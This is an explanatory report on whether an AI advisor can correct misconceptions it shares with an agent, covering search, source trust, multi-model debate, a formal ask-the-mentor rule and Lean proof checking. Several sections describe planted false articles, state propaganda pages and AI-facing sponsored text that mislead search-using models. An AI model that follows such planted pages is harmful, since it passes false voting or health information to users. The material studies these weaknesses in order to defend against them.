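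### Ranking the pages

Models can rely too heavily on the first search result. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built a search engine and a set of invented websites with 15,476 articles. The events were fictional, so models could not answer from memory. The researchers then placed one convincing false article at the top of the first set of results. The true articles were still available, and the models could run unlimited searches.

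With the false article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 used its search and reading tools an average of 6.6 times per question, barely more than the 6.5 times without the false article. Both models remained confident in their wrong answers. A small group of people using the same search engine scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the true articles contained enough information to answer the questions.

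This is a severe test, since each false article was written for the question it appeared with. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, and the researchers did not tell the models to compare sources. They also put the false article only in the top position, so a false page lower down might do less harm.

The Arizona error can survive without anyone planting a page, because pages with the old deadline may still be online and rank above newer ones. All six models did fairly poorly on questions about Arizona, which led De la Fuente and colleagues to suspect that up-to-date information was hard to find. Accuracy on questions about Ohio ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that differences between the models mattered more there.

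The audit's numbers suggest that the correct Arizona deadline could be found. Five models gave the old deadline at least once, but only seven of the 12 answers were outdated or inaccurate, so at least three of those five models must have avoided the error in one of the two languages. Some may have done so only by leaving the deadline out.

Similar errors persisted for rules that had changed much earlier. In 2024, Minnesota changed who may witness an absentee ballot, yet seven of 12 answers about the documents a voter needs were outdated or inaccurate, often because they gave the old witness rule.

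### Choosing whom to trust

When pages disagree, models tend to choose an institution's claim over an individual's, but repeating a claim can override this tendency. Schuster and colleagues also found that models favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Most models rarely chose the option "can't be answered", even though they had too little information to settle the disagreement. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping most of the preference for institutions.

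Preferring official sources should help with the classical music myth if a health or research body has clearly refuted it. But if ten parenting websites repeat the myth, they may outweigh the one refutation, despite its higher quality.

For the Arizona deadline, whether a page covers the 2026 rule matters more than who published it. A government page can be out of date, or it can give the permanent rule without mentioning the temporary law. In the audit, government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, yet the two models had the highest accuracy, at 89% and 84% in English.

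### Weighing the page against memory

A model that finds the right page may still give the answer it learned in training. How often this happens depends on the evidence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several earlier experiments:

- In a 2021 study, models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time when researchers had simply replaced a name in a passage.
- In a 2024 study, models followed fluent, coherent text that contradicted their memory 96% of the time.
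- In a 2022 study, models that received 50 to 100 passages gave the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

A tendency to follow the text helps only when the text is right. According to the same paper, GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that relied on its own knowledge fell from 89% to 34% when the prompt contained plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *FIDES* that a model's memory conflicts with retrieved text mainly at the few tokens that determine the answer. In the Arizona case, a model could copy nearly everything from an up-to-date page and still write "business" instead of "calendar". Their method gives the retrieved text more influence at those tokens, and it beat the best comparable method by 3 to 13 percentage points at following the text. It would also make a model follow a false page more closely.

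Models that share an error may also be easier to mislead. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), models received conflicting evidence in two languages. They were worst at choosing between the conflicting pieces of evidence when they had no correct memory in either language. A model with a misconception lacks the correct memory that would help it recognise the better page.

### Search results and the psychology myths

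Koopman and Zuccon tested whether retrieved text changed models' answers about the 50 psychology myths. They searched a fixed collection of web passages for each myth and gave the models the top result. The share of myths that Llama 4 accepted fell from 8% to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's share rose from 8% to 10%. The rise is one myth out of 50, so it is weak evidence of harm, but it shows that a search result doesn't always help.

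The researchers then replaced the search results with AI-written passages supporting each myth. Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, while Llama 4 accepted only 4%. All four models had rejected most of these myths without any passage, so a one-sided page can override a correct memory.

The prompt asked the models to answer "given the following information", so some of them may have been following that instruction. Still, Llama 4 had the same prompt and wasn't misled. It also did better with ordinary search results than without them, so a model can use good evidence without accepting everything it reads.

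Live search could do better or worse than this experiment. It would usually return several pages, some of which might refute the myth, but the first might come from a company selling music for babies.

### AI-written and planted pages

Search doesn't give a model an independent source, because it returns many of the pages that models learned from. New pages can contain corrections, but they can also contain old errors that an AI has repeated. Suppose a website uses a chatbot to write a voting guide that gives Arizona's old deadline. Another chatbot may then find the guide and treat it as further evidence for the old rule. Schuster and colleagues review earlier research which found that models favour AI-written text and claims that appear often. Both tendencies would make the problem worse.

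Some people publish false pages on purpose. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Pro-Kremlin websites already produced such stories in bulk, and at least one now uses AI to publish more. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots with internet access two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

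The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

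These results suggest that models can often recognise planted stories when good reporting is available. NPR also cites Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story in the test, so the results may not apply to a local rumour that nobody has investigated.

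Publishers can also show AI agents material that human readers may not see. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) covered the election audit for Time magazine. A version of the article formatted for AI agents begins with "reference facts" about the Project Management Institute, a professional body. These are clearly labelled as sponsored, and nothing suggests that they are false, but a model that ignored the label could mistake an organisation's description of itself for Time's reporting.

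### What audits of chatbots have found

Chatbots with search still make many mistakes about elections. In an early test from February 2024, election officials rated half of the answers from five models inaccurate (Los Angeles Times, *AI doesn’t have all the answers*, 2024). Four of the five gave the same outdated answer about voter registration in Nevada (AP, *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*, 2024). The testers used developer interfaces, whose answers can differ from those of the public chatbots.

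Results from 2026 are better, although the questions and grading differ:

| Audit | Was search on? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, reported in May | Not stated | Nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, June | Yes | 12% of English answers and 18% of Spanish ones were outdated or inaccurate |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Not stated, but the answers cited many web pages | 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate |

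The first result comes from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) and the second from de la Fuente and colleagues. These researchers chose ten states partly because the states' rules had changed or were in dispute, so the error rates they found are probably higher than the national average.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the third result, from a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The full project collected about 152,000 answers with nearly 1.6 million citations, or roughly ten per answer, so many of the answers must have drawn on web pages. On voting questions, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. About 6% of the logistics answers could have misled a voter into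 missing a deadline, for example.

NPR covered this test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

The chatbots differed widely, so many of these errors were not shared by all the models, which is encouraging for an agent that needs an advisor. But none of these audits compared answers to the same questions with search on and off, so they can't show how many errors search prevented or which step failed to correct the rest.

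### Which shared errors can search correct?

| Shared error | Does search help? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Missing recent news | Usually | The model doesn't search |
| A fact or rule that has changed | Often, especially if the query includes the date | Old pages rank higher or outnumber new ones |
| A missing rare fact | Yes, if a page states it | Search finds nothing, or finds a wrong value |
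| A widely debunked myth | Somewhat; current models already reject most of them | The model reads a one-sided page |
| A myth with few refutations | Less | Many pages repeat the myth |
| A planted news story | Usually, once someone has checked it | Only the planted pages cover the subject |
| A default, such as assuming American law | Yes, if the query names the right country | The model builds the assumption into its query |
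| Outdated code | Partly | The model keeps the old function despite reading the documentation |
| An error on every available page | No | The search appears to confirm the error |

For rare facts, search can replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case in which a model had memorised the correct value of an identifier, but the final calculation used a different value from a web search. In other cases, the search found nothing useful and the model gave no answer, although it might have answered correctly from memory. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which irrelevant results lead a model to answer a question it should have declined.

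### What does an advisor's search add?

If the agent can already search, an advisor's search is useful only if it differs from the agent's. Two models that send the same query to the same search engine will get the same pages. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, an advisor that repeated the agent's search would have gotten the same false article as its top result.

An advisor might search when the agent doesn't. On news questions without a time cue, GPT-5 mini failed to search 18% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 23%. If those decisions were independent, both would fail to search on only about 4% of such questions (0.18 × 0.23). If the same questions seemed familiar to both, they could both fail to search on as many as 18%. Shared misconceptions are probably closer to the second case, because both models would be confident in the same wrong answer.

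The advisor might also find different pages. Gemini cited a much wider mix of sources than GPT-5.5, and it was the only model in the audit that never gave Arizona's old deadline. One question isn't enough to tell whether the wider mix was the reason, but the result shows that an advisor can be right when most other models aren't.

Some of this benefit may come from searching twice, whichever model does it. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better response when he asks them to look at the evidence again. GPT-5.5 likewise improved its code by reviewing its own work. A fair test of an advisor would therefore compare its search with a second search by the agent.

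The agent should send the advisor the original question without its own answer or search terms, and tell the advisor to search even if it is confident. The agent can then compare the pages they used. If both relied on the same voting guide for the Arizona deadline, they have only one source. If one found the temporary law itself, the agent can read it to see which deadline applies in 2026.

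## Which shared errors could an AI advisor never correct?

An AI advisor can't correct an error it shares with an agent if neither of them learned the truth and neither can work it out, look it up or observe it. Most of the errors described so far don't meet all of those conditions. An advisor may still fail to correct them, because the agent never asks or the advisor makes the same mistake.

### The argument that an advisor can't help

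Suppose an agent accepts that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and its advisor learned from much the same web pages. The argument against relying on the advisor goes like this:

1. The agent asks for advice only when it is unsure.
2. Models are confident about the misconceptions they share.
3. So the agent never asks about a shared misconception.
4. If it did ask, the advisor would confirm the error, having learned it from the same sources.

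If all of this is true, the advisor will never correct the misconception. Its good advice on other questions could even hide the problem by making both models look reliable.

### A formal rule for asking a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) formalizes the idea of asking when unsure. Its theoretical agent can hand any decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a program known to be safe.

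The agent has a set of hypotheses about how the world works, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. It takes the most probable hypotheses until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst case across those hypotheses. Let Y be the value of that worst case, on a scale from 0 to 1.

To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about how the mentor behaves, at random in proportion to their probabilities. It calculates X, the value it would expect if the mentor acted in that world. It hands over the decision if:

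X > Y + Z

Z is a random positive number, for instance between 0 and 2. If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the agent asks only when Z is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. The agent also asks whenever Y is 0, that is, when every plan might earn nothing.

An agent with a misconception will rarely ask the mentor under this rule. If it assigns nearly all of its probability to hypotheses in which the misconception is true, it will usually expect the mentor to do no better than it could itself.

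Caution can sometimes prevent harm without advice, though. Suppose an agent helping an Arizona voter fix a ballot signature assigns 97% probability to the old deadline, 10 November, and 3% to the correct one, 8 November. If the hypotheses it considers must cover 95% of the probability, it considers only the old deadline and may act on 9 November, which is too late. If they must cover 99%, it considers both dates and acts by 8 November. The voter then meets the deadline, even though the agent asked nobody and still thinks the old rule probably applies.

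Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's initial hypotheses include the true description of the world and the mentor's actual behaviour, but not that the mentor is right about anything. An agent that ends up as mistaken as its mentor therefore still satisfies the guarantee.

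A second result is that a sufficiently cautious agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before. The mentor could still cause it, so the result protects against a new disaster only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause one. Cohen and Hutter also warn about designs in which a mentor watches the agent and steps in, because the mentor may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster. An advisor that reviews an agent's plans has the same weakness.

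The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns twice as much. The agent learns from the rewards and ends up choosing heads more than half the time. A chatbot that repeats the knuckle-cracking myth usually gets no such feedback from the world.

This agent would need far too much computing power to build, except with very simple hypotheses. Still, it shows that a guarantee about asking for help can hold even when the helper is wrong.

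### Does an agent ask only when it is unsure?

Current models often behave this way when they decide whether to search. For instance, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast almost never searched when given Pathirage and Srijomkwan's general-knowledge questions.

But developers could change this by having the agent consult its advisor on every high-stakes answer, or on a random sample of answers it is confident about. Suppose a misconception affects 100 of the agent's confident answers, and the agent sends a random 5% of its confident answers to the advisor. There is a 99.4% chance that it will send at least one of the 100. The agent can therefore ask about a misconception it doesn't suspect, although asking helps only if the advisor objects.

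### Are models always confident in shared misconceptions?

A model's confidence should depend on how one-sided its training text is. In the worked example about knuckle-cracking, the model gave the myth a probability of 0.7. If the software sampled ten answers at random, all ten would repeat the myth only about 3% of the time, so the sample would nearly always reveal the model's doubt.

If 99% of passages asserted the myth, there would be about a 90% chance that all ten answers repeated it. Post-training can change these probabilities, so a model's confidence in the myth may not match how often its training text asserts it.

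The premise therefore holds best for errors that almost every source repeats, which are also the errors a second model is most likely to have learned.

### Would the advisor confirm the error?

An AI advisor often doesn't share the agent's errors. In the worked example based on Gorbett and colleagues' correlations, the advisor disagreed with more than half of them.

An advisor that shares an error will, almost by definition, repeat it when it answers the same question in the same way. But a more technical wording, a written calculation or a search might lead it to a different answer.

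An advisor can also confirm an error that it doesn't share. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from digital forensics. Models received an examiner's interpretation of when someone had last opened certain files. The interpretation relied on the unsupported premise that Windows 10 stops recording access times by default. The models had the knowledge to object, but most confirmed the interpretation. Asking them to check each premise separately might have helped.

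### What happens when similar models debate

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) analyses this process mathematically. Estornell and Liu assumed that a model first infers the idea behind a question and then writes an answer that expresses it. Each answer the model reads makes some ideas more probable and others less, and these effects multiply together.

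Suppose a model favours the truth over a misconception by 4 to 1. It then reads answers that state the misconception, and it treats each one as twice as likely to appear if the misconception is true than if it is false. After two such answers the odds are even, and after five they are 8 to 1 in favour of the misconception. The model has treated the five answers as independent evidence, although they may all trace back to the same web page.

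Estornell and Liu proved that with enough copies of one model, a round of debate almost never changes the leading idea. Enough similar answers will also outweigh the other answers, and even the question itself. Average accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more of the models share a misconception.

Debate could still correct a majority despite these results. In the example, a single argument that is 100 times as likely to appear under the true answer as under the majority's would shift the odds to 12.5 to 1 in favour of the true answer. The results about drowning out also concern large groups, while an agent and its advisor are only two models. Estornell and Liu suggest that shared training data causes shared misconceptions, but they did not test this by changing the data.

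They proposed three remedies:

- keep only the answers that differ most from one another
- keep only the answers most relevant to the question
- have a model list the misconceptions in each answer, refute them and correct the answer

They tested all three remedies together on older models. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 was right 61% of the time on its own, 63% after a debate among six copies, and 69% with the remedies. On arithmetic, the figures were 53%, 88% and 93%. Debate probably helped GPT-3.5 more on arithmetic because a faulty calculation is easier to point out than a myth, though weaker models gained much less from debating arithmetic.

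Mixing models did not solve the problem either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 and three of Mistral 7B scored 56% on TruthfulQA with the remedies, less than GPT-3.5 alone. If every answer states the same myth, the remedies have no different answer to keep, and a model can refute the myth only if it has some way to recognise it.

### Can copies of one model correct each other?

Copies of one model share all their training data, so they are a strict test of whether an advisor trained on the same data can help. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, ran 6,925 debates on difficult multiple-choice questions, each among three copies of one model without web access. Debate changed the majority answer from wrong to right 804 times and from right to wrong 251 times.

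The balance varied between models. Debate overturned none of the correct majorities of the one DeepSeek model tested, but it overturned an average of 25% among six Qwen models. One panel of GLM-4.6 models answered 200 questions with these results:

| Majority before debate | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 146 | 6 |
| Wrong | 5 | 43 |

So one copy can correct another, which refutes the strongest form of the argument. But many of the corrections may have come from questions where one of the three copies was right from the start, since copies can answer differently by chance. Correction should be much harder when all three start with the same wrong answer. Even with the easier cases included, the GLM panel corrected only five of its 48 wrong majority answers.

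Debate can also create agreement on a wrong answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open-weight models, comparing three copies of each model that debated with three that reconsidered their answers separately. Debate improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point over a vote on the first answers. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common with debate than with separate reconsideration. By the end of longer debates, the three copies together provided roughly one independent opinion.

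The copies often changed their answers before doing any reasoning of their own. Batra and colleagues interrupted Qwen3.5-9B just after it had read the other answers and made it answer immediately. In 65% of the cases where it later changed its answer, it already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. An explanation written after reading another model's answer may therefore justify a choice the model has already made, so it is weak evidence that the model checked anything.

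Becker and colleagues studied errors that come from a document. They gave a false passage to one, two or all three copies of a model, then compared letting the copies debate with having them vote without discussion. With one misinformed copy, debate was never significantly better than voting, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. With two or three misinformed copies, debate was up to 24 points better. When the copies voted, a one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points.

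The recovery among misinformed copies is encouraging for errors that come from a bad search result, because a model given a false passage may have learned the right answer earlier. It is weaker evidence that models can correct misconceptions from pretraining, since they may have no right answer to return to.

### Does a different advisor help more?

Goel and colleagues studied a related question by having a small supervisor model, already trained for a task, label examples that a larger student model then learned from. They did this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks.

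| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The student ended up better than its supervisor. It gained more on tasks where the two models had initially made different mistakes, and the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy, and adjusting for them weakened the correlation to −0.35.

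The supervisor correctly answered some questions that the student would have missed even after training on correct labels. When the supervisor trained the student instead, the student got 42% of these questions right. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, but the result suggests that a weaker model can pass on knowledge that a stronger one doesn't have. Goel and colleagues estimate that a student that made full use of both models' knowledge would reach about 89%.

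The experiment involved training rather than advice, and the models had at most 9 billion parameters. It doesn't prove that the differences between the models caused the gains. Still, it supports the first reply to the argument, that an advisor may recall something the agent did not.

### When checking is easier than answering

Another reply is that an advisor may be able to check an answer it could not have produced. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but it is easy to confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks like this, and suggest that the advantage may be larger when the overseeing model differs more from the one it checks.

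Popular misconceptions can rarely be checked so quickly. To test whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, someone has to compare the joints of people who do it with those of people who don't. An advisor without access to such a study can only compare the agent's claim with what it has learned itself.

### Can reasoning correct the written record?

Mathematics offers the best evidence that AI can find errors in its own sources. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, confirmed all five. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found one of them in a proof in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, which had described some functions incorrectly. The test doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed.

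A much larger case is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages.

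In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of code. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report that Lean checked every logical step.

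The work exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to a claim that the 1986 proof depended on. The theorem was still true, and Axiom supplied a new proof.

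A model trained only on the published papers would probably have accepted the 1986 argument, and an advisor trained on the same papers would have had little reason to object. Lean did not rely on what either model had learned, and it rejects a faulty step however many papers cite it. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI can never correct an error in the sources it learned from.

However, it is evidence about AI working with people and a checker, and few subjects have a checker like Lean. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it can't verify an empirical fact such as a chromosome count. It also checks only the statement someone has written in code, which may differ from the theorem they had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, recommends testing AI-written code before relying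 on the result.

### How far "never" holds

Shared errors differ in what it takes to correct them:

| What the correction needs | Examples | Could an advisor never correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two models | A fact that one model fails to recall, a slip in arithmetic, a widely debunked myth built into a question | No, though it may fail to |
| A tool or a search | A changed voting deadline, an invented software package, a subtle gap in a long proof | Only if it has no suitable tool or source |
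| A new observation or a person who knows | The number of human chromosomes before 1956, a rule that nobody wrote down, the country a user lives in | Yes, until someone supplies the missing information |

In the first row, an advisor trained on the same sources can correct the error unaided. The agent is more likely to get the correction if it asks an open question before sharing its own answer. A myth with few refutations is a borderline case, because two models that both favour it have no reliable sign that they should look further.

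In the second row, a tool changes the answer because the tool doesn't depend on what the models learned. A package registry meets this condition more reliably than a search, which may return the pages that misled the models. The advisor also has to use the tool even when it is confident, which developers can require.

"Never" comes closest to being true in the third row. In 1950, an advisor trained on biology textbooks could at best have suggested counting the chromosomes again. Someone would still have had to prepare the cells and look. An AI that controlled laboratory equipment could in principle do this itself and correct the error with new evidence that the textbooks could not provide.

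Sometimes the missing information is easy to get. If a user asks in Spanish for the emergency number, neither model can tell whether the user is in Mexico or Spain, but the agent can ask. Likewise, if nobody wrote down who may see an online shop's invoices, the advisor can point out that the rule is missing, and the shop's owner can supply it.
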